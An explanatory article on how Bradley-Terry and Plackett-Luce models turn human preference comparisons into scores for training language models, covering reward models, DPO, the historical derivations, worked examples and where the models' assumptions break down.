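# Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models in learning from human preferences, and how to add graded preference distances

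## How language models learn from comparisons

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce are statistical models that turn comparisons into scores. Bradley-Terry applies to choices between two items, and Plackett-Luce applies to ranked lists. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use both to train on human preferences. People pick the response they prefer from two or more responses to the same request, and a training procedure uses many thousands of these choices to learn how to score a response's quality. In their usual form, both models account for which response a person preferred, but not by how much. A preference distance is a number that adds this information to training.

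A language model is first trained to predict text, which alone does not make it a useful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a large model that had only this first training. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name and then drifted into state governors, gambling law and the calendar. Developers fix this in a later phase called post-training. They show the model good answers to imitate, train it on preferences, and reward it for correct answers in tasks where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. Preferences matter most where no program can check the answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot nobody can verify by rule.

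### Why people compare responses

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by having people compare short video clips instead of scoring each one, say from 1 to 5. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. They also tested how the choice affected learning, using a program in place of the human. In one version, the program indicated only which of two clips had earned more reward; in the other, it gave the true reward of each clip, which the learner was trained to predict. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so much in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari, neither version was consistently better.

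In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people do better when they compare items than when they give each one a number. They ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to choose which of two items had the larger number, then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors in the same way. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks, but the size of the advantage varied widely. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% when people compared and 46% when they gave numbers, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. For the quality of advertising taglines, where "error" could only mean disagreement between people, the error rates were 29% and 31%. Judging a chatbot's answer is probably more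 like judging a tagline than estimating a distance.

The test also counted only mistakes of order, so it did not measure the value of the extra information that ratings carry about the size of differences. Shah and colleagues studied this question theoretically. One comparison supplies at most one bit, while a rating out of 100 can take many values, so comparisons give better final estimates only when their noise is low enough to make up for the information they lack.

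Another weakness of ratings is that they shift with the setting. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored two responses side by side from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the resulting order with the order from ratings of each response on its own. The two disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons. (Random two-way choices would disagree half the time, so the figure presumably includes cases where one method gave a tie.) The researchers' explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they have something to compare with. *MENLO* (2025), a study covering 47 languages, found a related effect in language models acting as judges, which assigned scores substantially more reliably when they saw both responses at once.

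Two-way comparisons are used partly for practical reasons. *Llama 2* (2023) chose them mainly because they allowed the greatest diversity of prompts, and collected over a million comparisons.

### What a preference record contains

A basic record contains a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). The prompt is often the whole conversation before the two responses. Many datasets add a grade such as "slightly better" or "much better", and some add a reason. For example, the HelpSteer3-Preference annotators wrote one or two sentences to justify each choice.

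A "preferred" response is one judged better than the single alternative shown with it. Lambert points out that the comparison is still usable when both responses are correct or both are wrong.

Some teams collect longer rankings and split them into pairs. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

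People often disagree about which response is better. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that researchers and crowdworkers at Anthropic agreed only about 63% of the time. A training method that treated every recorded preference as fact would have to fit much of this noise, so the standard approach models the probability that a person prefers one response to another.

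### From choices to a loss

Suppose a model gives each response a score r(x, y). The score gap is the difference between the preferred and the rejected response:

Δ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

The Bradley-Terry model, whose assumptions need a discussion of their own, converts this gap into the probability that a person picks y_w. It does so with the sigmoid function:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

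A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Flipping the sign of a gap subtracts its percentage from 100%, so a gap of −1 gives 27%.

The scores themselves come from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Say four people compare responses A and B, and three of them pick A. If Δ is A's score minus B's, the probability of these four choices, in the order in which they came, is σ(Δ)³ × (1 − σ(Δ)). It is highest when σ(Δ) = 3/4, which means Δ = log 3, or about 1.1. (All logarithms here are natural.)

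Products of thousands of probabilities are awkward to compute with, so in practice one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flips the sign. The result is the log loss. Each record contributes

loss = −log σ(Δ)

and training makes the total as small as possible. In the example the total is 2.77 at Δ = 0, falls to 2.25 at Δ = 1.1, and climbs back to 2.51 at Δ = 2, because the one person who chose B makes a large gap expensive.

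A language model has no separate score to adjust for every response. It has a very large set of shared parameters, and training changes them in small steps in whatever direction lowers the loss. How hard one record pulls on the score gap follows from the slope of the loss, which has size 1 − σ(Δ):

| Score gap Δ | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Pull on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
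| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order affect training the most, while pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect.

### Training a reward model, then a policy

The older of the two training routes first fits the scores and then improves the language model. Christiano and colleagues showed that this route worked on hard control problems. With 700 human comparisons per task, their simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The team also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior that had no reward function.

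Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. To make a reward model, they copy it, replace the last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the copy with the log loss above. The reward model can be smaller than the model it will help to train. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used only reward models with 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, their zero point is arbitrary, and the paper shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstration answers averaged zero.

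Next comes the policy, the language model that will actually produce responses. It generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy. This divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. The constant β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

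The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem in the game of Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played endless rallies. The penalty keeps the policy close to π_ref, where the reward model's scores are still informative.

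This step uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The objective has an exact solution, which the next route depends on:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. If the scores of two responses to the same prompt differ by Δ, the exact solution multiplies the starting model's odds between them by exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. Real training never reaches the exact solution, but errors in the size of a gap can matter even when the responses are ranked correctly.

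### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. It uses a substitution that takes only a few lines.

The exact solution can be derived by dividing the objective by β and changing its sign, which turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Written in terms of π_opt and Z(x), this average equals KL(π, π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_opt.

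On its own this is of little practical use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry probability needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is an expression in probabilities that any language model can compute, so the policy under training can take the place of π_opt:

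loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

It is the same log loss as before, with β log(π/π_ref) as the score. A response scores high if the policy is more likely to produce it than the starting model was. Suppose training has made the preferred response 1.5 times as likely and the rejected response half as likely. With β = 0.1, the score gap is 0.1 × log 3, or 0.11, which gives the preferred response a 53% probability of winning the comparison. The loss is 0.64, down from 0.69 at the start, when every score was zero.

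Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can also fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability drops faster. To guard against this, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adds a second term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue. The Llama 3 team, working at a much larger scale, found that DPO needed less compute than PPO and performed better, particularly at following instructions. They still trained a reward model, which they used to pick the best of 10 to 30 candidate responses for the language model to imitate. Many developers combine DPO with a reward model in this way.

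### "Much better" and "slightly better"

Neither loss has a term for the grade. A labeler might mark one pair "much better" because the rejected response recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and another "slightly better" because the preferred response has a tidier layout. If the model's score gap is 1 for both pairs, each pair has a loss of 0.31, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.27.

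Developers often collect graded preferences but discard the grades before training. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers indicated how strong each preference was, but the team removed the pairs with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as "binary and of equal weight". The annotators for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* chose among four levels of strength, which Meta used as a filter, training only on pairs from the top two. Lambert reported in late 2026 that reducing graded labels to a plain choice was still the most common practice. He added that some developers had improved their models by using the strength of the preference, but that no standard method had emerged. Most training runs therefore treat a pair graded "slightly better" the same as one graded "much better", if they include the weaker pair at all.

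## The Bradley-Terry model and its assumptions

Bradley-Terry gives each item a positive number p, its strength. The probability that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = p_i/(p_i + p_j)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. The sigmoid form used to train language models is the same formula in other units. If r_i is the logarithm of p_i, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p_i gives

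P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Strengths of 3 and 1 become scores of 1.1 and 0, and the gap of 1.1 again gives 75%. Strengths are easier to work with on paper, but scores suit neural networks, which can output any number, positive or negative.

The model sets the probabilities for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n items with only n − 1 free parameters, so it can predict comparisons nobody has made. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyzes a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, in which no taster compared version 3 with version 4. The strengths estimated from the other pairs are 0.229 for version 3 and 0.143 for version 4, so the model predicts that version 3 would win 62% of the time. How far to trust this prediction depends on the model's assumptions.

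### Chess, handwriting and roast pork

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players. Tournament organizers ranked players by their number of wins, which fails when a tournament breaks off early and some players have played more games than others. Zermelo also thought that counting wins overrated mediocre players. Suppose one master and n beginners all play each other once, and the master wins all n games. The beginners win (n − 1)/2 games each on average, by beating one another, so the master's total is only about twice theirs, however large the difference in skill. Zermelo proposed estimating the players' strengths by maximum likelihood, which is still how reward models are trained, and tried this on the New York tournament of 1924. The paper appears in English in his *Collected Works* (2013).

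Around the same time, the psychologist Louis Thurstone was studying how people compare things that have no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that a person shown the same two samples again sometimes reverses their choice. He explained this by supposing that each sample produces a range of impressions around a typical one, and that the person picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. How often each sample is chosen then shows how far apart the typical impressions are. Thurstone's formula differs from Zermelo's, but this account of judgment is now the usual justification for both.

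Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at Zermelo's formula independently in 1952. Bradley had come to the subject through taste testing, where no natural scale exists and tasters tire quickly, so it helps to give them only two samples at a time. One example in their paper was a comparison of roast pork from hogs on different diets. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes their advice to compare items by the logarithms of the strengths. Today's reward models use these logarithms as scores.

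### From noisy impressions to the sigmoid

Thurstone's account leads to the Bradley-Terry formula if the noise has a particular shape. Suppose response i makes the impression

U_i = r_i + ε_i

where r_i is its score and ε_i is random noise, and the person picks the response with the larger U. Let every ε be an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value of at most t is exp(−e^(−t)). This is a lopsided bell curve, with a longer tail on the high side.

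Writing p_j for e^(r_j), the probability that response j makes an impression of at most u is

exp(−e^(−(u − r_j))) = exp(−p_j e^(−u))

The same expression holds for response i, and differentiating it gives the density of U_i at u:

p_i e^(−u) exp(−p_i e^(−u))

Response i wins if its impression is u and j's is lower. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all values of u gives

P(i beats j) = ∫ p_i e^(−u) exp(−(p_i + p_j) e^(−u)) du

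Substituting z = e^(−u) turns this into a simple exponential integral from 0 to infinity:

P(i beats j) = ∫ p_i exp(−(p_i + p_j) z) dz = p_i/(p_i + p_j)

Response i wins exactly when ε_j − ε_i is smaller than the score gap Δ = r_i − r_j. This happens with probability σ(Δ), so the difference between two Gumbel noises follows the standard logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is σ. This distribution is symmetric, unlike the Gumbel, and has a standard deviation of about 1.8.

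One reason to assume Gumbel noise is that the Gumbel distribution often describes the largest of many random quantities. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this argument to work from 1967. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, it follows a normal distribution and Thurstone's model results. If the strongest stimulus determines the impression, the noise is typically Gumbel and Bradley-Terry results. It is hard to say which account better describes someone reading two chatbot answers. Data from pairs cannot settle the shape of the noise, because other, rather odd noise distributions give exactly the same probabilities for pairs, as Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. If people also choose among three items, Gumbel noise is the only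 independent noise that fits.

Normal and Gumbel noise give almost the same predictions. After a suitable change of units, the two win-probability curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. At a score gap of 1, the stronger item wins 73% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 72% under Thurstone. The difference matters more at large gaps, because normal noise makes upsets much rarer. At a gap of 5, the weaker item wins once in 150 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and once in about 600 under Thurstone. A mislabeled pair can therefore add much more loss under Thurstone's model. If the response labeled as worse scores 10 higher than the other, the log loss is 10 under Bradley-Terry and about 20 under Thurstone. Since human labels contain many errors, this is a practical argument for Bradley-Terry's logistic form, in addition to its easier arithmetic.

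Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the model, many of which do not involve noise. One requires odds to multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Another requires an item's total number of wins to contain all the information in the data about its strength. A third picks the probabilities with the most entropy (uncertainty) among those that make each item's expected number of wins equal its observed number. The model also follows from Luce's choice axiom, a rule about choices from larger sets. These derivations show what else one assumes by using the formula, and the rule about odds is a strong assumption, but they are not evidence that people choose this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the model as deliberately minimal and as a local approximation to a complex process,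 which seems right.

### Fitting three items by hand

Differentiating the log loss, −log σ(Δ), gives a slope of −σ(−Δ), where σ(−Δ) is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person did not make. A training step raises the preferred item's score, and lowers the rejected item's, in proportion to this probability. Now add up the effect on one item over all its comparisons. If the model gave the item a probability P of winning, a win pushes its score up by 1 − P and a loss pushes it down by P. The total push is the number of wins minus the sum of the probabilities, so it vanishes when

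actual wins = expected wins

for every item. Zermelo derived this condition for chess players.

The roast pork data are small enough to fit on paper. Two judges each compared every pair of diets five times:

| Diet | Wins, judge 1 | Wins, judge 2 | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The table omits who beat whom, but the model can be fitted from the totals alone. For judge 1, diets 2 and 3 have equal wins, so they have equal strengths. If diet 1 has strength 1 and the other two have strength s, diet 1's expected number of wins in its ten comparisons is 10 × 1/(1 + s). It won one, so setting this equal to 1 gives s = 9. The score gap between diet 1 and either of the others is log 9, or about 2.2.

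The combined data need some repetition. With ten comparisons per pair, the condition for diet 1 is

8 = 10 p_1/(p_1 + p_2) + 10 p_1/(p_1 + p_3)

which rearranges to

p_1 = 8 / (10/(p_1 + p_2) + 10/(p_1 + p_3))

Zermelo's method puts the current guesses on the right, reads off a better value on the left, does the same for the other items, and repeats. Rescaling the strengths after each round so that they add up to 1 gives:

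| Round | Diet 1 | Diet 2 | Diet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.418 | 0.329 |
| 3 | 0.249 | 0.424 | 0.327 |
| Final | 0.248 | 0.427 | 0.325 |

In round 2, for example, diet 1 gets 8/(10/0.667 + 10/0.600) = 0.253, which rescaling brings to 0.252. The final strengths give diet 1 a 37% chance against diet 2 and a 43% chance against diet 3, which makes 8.0 expected wins in 20 comparisons, as required. The logarithms of the strengths, shifted to average zero, give scores of −0.27, 0.27 and 0.00.

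A reward model's scores all depend on the same parameters, so it usually cannot satisfy the condition for each response separately. But the shared parameters also let it score responses that nobody has compared.

### What the comparisons leave open

Shifting the pork scores to average zero was arbitrary, because a constant added to every score cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The shift multiplies every strength by the same factor, and Bradley removes this ambiguity by making the strengths add up to 1. In language-model data, both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so one can add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. If a reward model gives a poem 5 and an answer about taxes 2, those scores therefore don't show that the poem is better. The best policy does not depend on these constants either, since the term Z(x) in its formula absorbs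 them.

Bradley-Terry scores measure differences in quality in units of noise. Suppose the true difference in quality between two responses is d and the noise is s times as large as standard Gumbel noise. Then the probability of picking the better response is σ(d/s), so only the ratio d/s affects the choices. The usual formula sets s to 1, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes explicit by deriving Bradley-Terry from a more general model. For example, if d = 1, a careful judge with s = 0.5 picks the better response 88% of the time, and a hurried judge with s = 2 picks it 62% of the time. Fitting the usual formula to each judge's choices separately would give score gaps of 2 and 0.5. Elo chess ratings follow almost the same logic but use a different unit. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1 corresponds to about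 174 points.

Sometimes the data do not determine a finite gap. If A beats B in all of five comparisons, the likelihood is σ(Δ)^5, which keeps rising toward 1 as Δ grows but never reaches it. The same happens whenever the items split into two groups and one group wins every comparison between them. Finite scores exist only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Zermelo already knew that the ratio of strengths goes to zero when one group always loses. Bradley gives an example by altering the taste test so that versions 2 and 3 always beat versions 1 and 4. The strengths of 1 and 4 both fall to zero, but the comparisons between them still fix their ratio at 23 to 34.

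Unanimous comparisons are rare in a taste test but normal in language-model training, where a pair of responses often gets only one judgment. If each response had its own free score, minimizing the loss would push nearly all the score gaps toward infinity. Shared parameters prevent some of this, because widening one gap may narrow another. A large network can still fit almost every label in its training set, and the gaps then grow until training ends or a penalty on large scores stops them. The growth slows as a gap widens, because the magnitude of the loss's slope falls from 0.0067 at a gap of 5 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10. In DPO, where the score is β log(π/π_ref), an unlimited gap means that the probability of the rejected response goes toward zero relative to that of the preferred one, whatever the value of β.

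### Where the assumptions fail

When the data follow the Bradley-Terry model, maximum likelihood recovers the true score gaps as the number of comparisons grows. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces this result through a long series of papers. The guarantee depends on five assumptions: each response has one score, the noise is equally large in every pair, judgments are independent, no judge declares a tie, and all judges belong to a single population.

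The first of these rules out cycles. If A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A must beat C more than half the time. But a sensible person's choices can form a cycle. Suppose a reader picks the more accurate answer when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the shorter answer otherwise. A is the longest and most accurate, C is the shortest and least accurate, and B is halfway between them. The reader sees no obvious difference in accuracy between A and B or between B and C, so picks B over A and C over B. The difference between A and C is obvious, so the reader picks A. No three scores can reproduce these choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same general explanation, that cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons.

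How often this matters depends on what is being compared. Bradley reports that the model usually fits data from food and consumer tests. In the taste test with four versions, chance alone would produce a larger gap between the predicted and actual counts about a third of the time. When the model failed, Bradley often found that one product had a characteristic that the others lacked. Answers to an open-ended prompt regularly differ in this way, since one might include a code sample and another a joke, so the model may not fit them as well as it fits food data.

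Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's equal-noise model both imply it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this condition on choices made by language models, including choices between outcomes in the Moral Machine dataset of traffic dilemmas. The violations were statistically significant for every combination of model and dataset, so random noise around one ranking could not explain them. These choices came from language models rather than people, but they matter wherever developers replace human annotators with a language model.

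Some researchers have dropped the single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses a model that scores a pair of responses together, and swapping the two flips the sign of the score. This model can represent a cycle, but it doesn't give each response a score of its own. Training then needs a new goal, because there may be no best response. One option is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

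The equal-noise assumption can fail even when there is no cycle. Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a typo. If 99% of people pick the clean copy, the implied score gap is 4.6. Suppose also that people are evenly divided between the copy with the typo and a very different answer. The model gives those two equal scores, so it predicts that the clean copy will beat the different answer 99% of the time. A typo is unlikely to have that much influence, and the true figure might be 55%. The prediction is wrong because the two copies share almost all their noise. Whatever a reader happens to like or dislike in one is also in the other, so it cancels out and only the typo affects the choice. Thurstone's full formula allowed for this with a correlation between the two noises and a separate noise level for each item, but his simplest case, meant for "rather coarse scaling", dropped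 these terms.

Whether judgments are independent mainly affects how far the estimates can be trusted. If ten annotators each judge the same pair ten times without changing their minds, and seven favor A, the record has 70 wins for A and 30 for B. The estimated gap is log(7/3), or 0.85. Treating these as 100 independent judgments gives a standard error of 0.22. But there are only ten independent opinions, so the standard error should be 0.69, which is too large to rule out a gap of zero. A habit that many judges share, such as favoring whichever response comes first, is a more serious problem because it shifts the estimate itself, and more data will not remove it. Similarly, playing White is an advantage in chess, and Mark Glickman notes in his introduction to Zermelo's paper that later models include a separate term for it.

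The two probabilities in the formula add up to 1, so the model doesn't allow ties. Zermelo counted a draw as half a win for each player. Many preference datasets force a choice or drop the tied pairs, and dropping them can greatly exaggerate a difference. If 90 of 100 people find two answers equally good, 8 prefer A and 2 prefer B, dropping the ties leaves a 4 to 1 vote, which implies a score gap of 1.4. Counting ties as half wins makes the vote 53 to 47 and the gap 0.12, but it still doesn't model how often people call a tie. Predicting that requires a model that gives ties their own probability.

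The roast pork judges show the problem with assuming a single population. According to the combined scores, diet 2 beats diet 1 in 63% of comparisons. Fitting the model to each judge separately gives 90% for judge 1 and 36% for judge 2. By Bradley's test, judges who shared one set of strengths would disagree at least this much less than 2% of the time. The combined data show almost no preference among the diets, although judge 1 had a strong one. Thurstone had warned in 1927 that pooling judges was safe only if prejudices for or against particular features did not divide the group.

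Pooling preferences can create a cycle even when each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses an example of this kind to argue that Bradley-Terry wastes data, since it could be valid for each person alone but not for the group. Its best fit for the group gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The average loss is then 0.69, compared with 0.64 for predicting the true rates of two in three.

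Collecting more pairs does not necessarily reveal such divisions. If half the judges pick A 90% of the time and the other half pick B 90% of the time, the anonymous data look the same as data from judges who are all indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying hidden types of judges requires rankings of three or more responses, rather than pairwise choices alone.

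## The Plackett-Luce model for ranked lists

The Bradley-Terry model compares two responses at a time. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to ranked lists by treating a ranking as if a person had picked the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on until only one was left. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of all responses not yet picked. The psychologist Duncan Luce published the rule for a single choice in 1959, and the statistician Robin Plackett applied it to whole rankings in 1975.

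Take three responses A, B and C with strengths 5, 3 and 2. A comes first with probability 5/10. With A gone, B beats C with probability 3/5, so the ranking A > B > C has a probability of 0.30. The other rankings work the same way:

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 5/10 × 3/5 | 0.300 |
| A > C > B | 5/10 × 2/5 | 0.200 |
| B > A > C | 3/10 × 5/7 | 0.214 |
| B > C > A | 3/10 × 2/7 | 0.086 |
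| C > A > B | 2/10 × 5/8 | 0.125 |
| C > B > A | 2/10 × 3/8 | 0.075 |

A is above B in three of these rankings, and their probabilities add up to 0.625, or 5/8. Bradley-Terry gives the same figure for A against B alone.

Now let r_1 be the score (the logarithm of the strength) of the response in first place, r_2 the score of the one in second place, and so on down to r_K. The general formula is

P(y_1 > y_2 > … > y_K) = ∏ e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_(i+1)) + … + e^(r_K))

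where the product runs from i = 1 to K − 1. The last place needs no factor, because only one response remains. With two responses there is a single factor, e^(r_1)/(e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)), which equals σ(r_1 − r_2), the Bradley-Terry probability. The training loss is again minus the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of K − 1 terms. For A > B > C it is −log 0.30, or 1.20.

If an annotator ranks only the best two of five responses, the probability of that answer is the product of the first two factors. If the annotator picks only the best one, the probability is the first factor.

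Ranking from worst to best gives slightly different probabilities than ranking from best to worst. Sorting responses by impressions with Gumbel noise gives exactly the probabilities in the table, but Gumbel noise is asymmetric, so a person who starts by rejecting the worst response follows a different model. If they reject responses with probabilities proportional to 1/strength, C comes last 48% of the time, compared with 51% in the table. With only two responses, both procedures give the same probabilities.

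### Luce's choice axiom

Luce derived the formula from his choice axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. If people pick A over B at odds of 5 to 3 when they see only those two, then adding C may take choices away from both, but the choices that still go to A or B must split 5 to 3. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives.

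The formula follows if every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen. We take any item as a reference and define each item's strength as its odds against the reference. These odds are the same in every set, so the probabilities within a set are proportional to the strengths. Since the probabilities add up to 1, each one equals the item's strength divided by the total strength of the set.

For rankings, the model also assumes that after each pick, the person chooses among the remaining responses as if they were the only ones offered. Someone who picks the most accurate response first and then orders the others by length violates this assumption.

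In the standard counterexample to the axiom, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Half the commuters should still drive, and the bus riders should split between the two buses. But under the axiom, the odds between car and red bus stay at 1 to 1. Since the two buses are equally attractive, each option would get a third of the commuters, and the share of bus riders would rise from 50% to 67%.

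Near-identical responses cause the same trouble in a ranked list, and they are likely when one language model writes the whole list. Say 100 people rank a response A, a near copy of A, and a very different response B. Half of them prefer B to both copies, half prefer both copies to B, and everyone orders the copies at random. B then comes first 50 times, last 50 times, and never in the middle. Plackett-Luce with equal strengths would put it in the middle a third of the time. Fitting the model to these rankings gives different answers depending on how much of each ranking one uses:

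| Data used | Estimated chance that B beats A |
|---|---|
| Best response only | 67% |
| Full ranking | 44% |
| All three pairs | 50% |

The true rate is 50%. With only the best responses, B looks too strong because the copies split their supporters' votes. With the full rankings, B looks too weak because a person who dislikes B ranks both copies above it, and the model counts this as two pieces of evidence. If Plackett-Luce were correct, all three methods would agree given enough data, so comparing them is an easy way to test the model.

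The problem grows when the list contains every response a language model could write. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the single-choice formula to this list, with the goal that a model produce each response as often as people would choose it. The target probability of a response is then e^(r(x, y)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible responses. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a drink suggestion. If people like coffee and tea equally, but the model can recommend coffee in three ways and tea in only one, a model that follows the formula will recommend coffee 75% of the time.

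### Splitting a ranking into pairs

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* applies the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair in a ranking instead of using the Plackett-Luce formula on the whole list. It divides each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Lambert explains that prompts with more responses would otherwise count for more because they produce more pairs.

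Plackett-Luce treats a ranking of nine items as eight successive choices, while the pairwise loss treats it as 36 independent comparisons, even though ranking A above B and B above C already puts A above C. For strengths of 5, 3 and 2, Plackett-Luce gives the ranking A > B > C a probability of 0.30, whereas multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 5/8 × 5/7 × 3/5 = 0.27. The product is lower partly because three independent comparisons would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, 21% of the time, and no ranking can produce a cycle.

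Statisticians call this kind of shortcut a composite likelihood. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that it is inherently less efficient than the joint likelihood of the ranking because it ignores how the comparisons depend on one another. This is true if Plackett-Luce is correct, but the pairwise loss still recovers the right scores given enough rankings, because every pair then follows Bradley-Terry. If Plackett-Luce is wrong, the pairwise loss can be safer, as the near-copies example shows.

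The methods also distribute their effort differently over the places in a list. At the start of training, when all the scores are equal, the loss for a ranking of four responses pushes on each score as follows:

| Place | Plackett-Luce | Sum over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| 2 | +0.42 | +0.50 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −1.08 | −1.50 |

For a ranking of four responses, the pairwise loss treats the top and bottom symmetrically. The Plackett-Luce loss has its largest gradient on the score of the last response, because that response was available at all three choices and never chosen. The third response was passed over twice and then chosen over the fourth, so the terms in its gradient nearly cancel.

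The Plackett-Luce model fills a ranking from the top, but it penalizes swaps near the top less than swaps near the bottom. Suppose four responses are ranked from strongest to weakest, and each is twice as strong as the next. Swapping the top two lowers the ranking's probability by a factor of about 1.6, while swapping the bottom two lowers it by a factor of 2. The top swap is penalized less because the strongest response, if it misses first place, is still the most likely to come second. Under the pairwise loss, either swap lowers the likelihood by a factor of 2.

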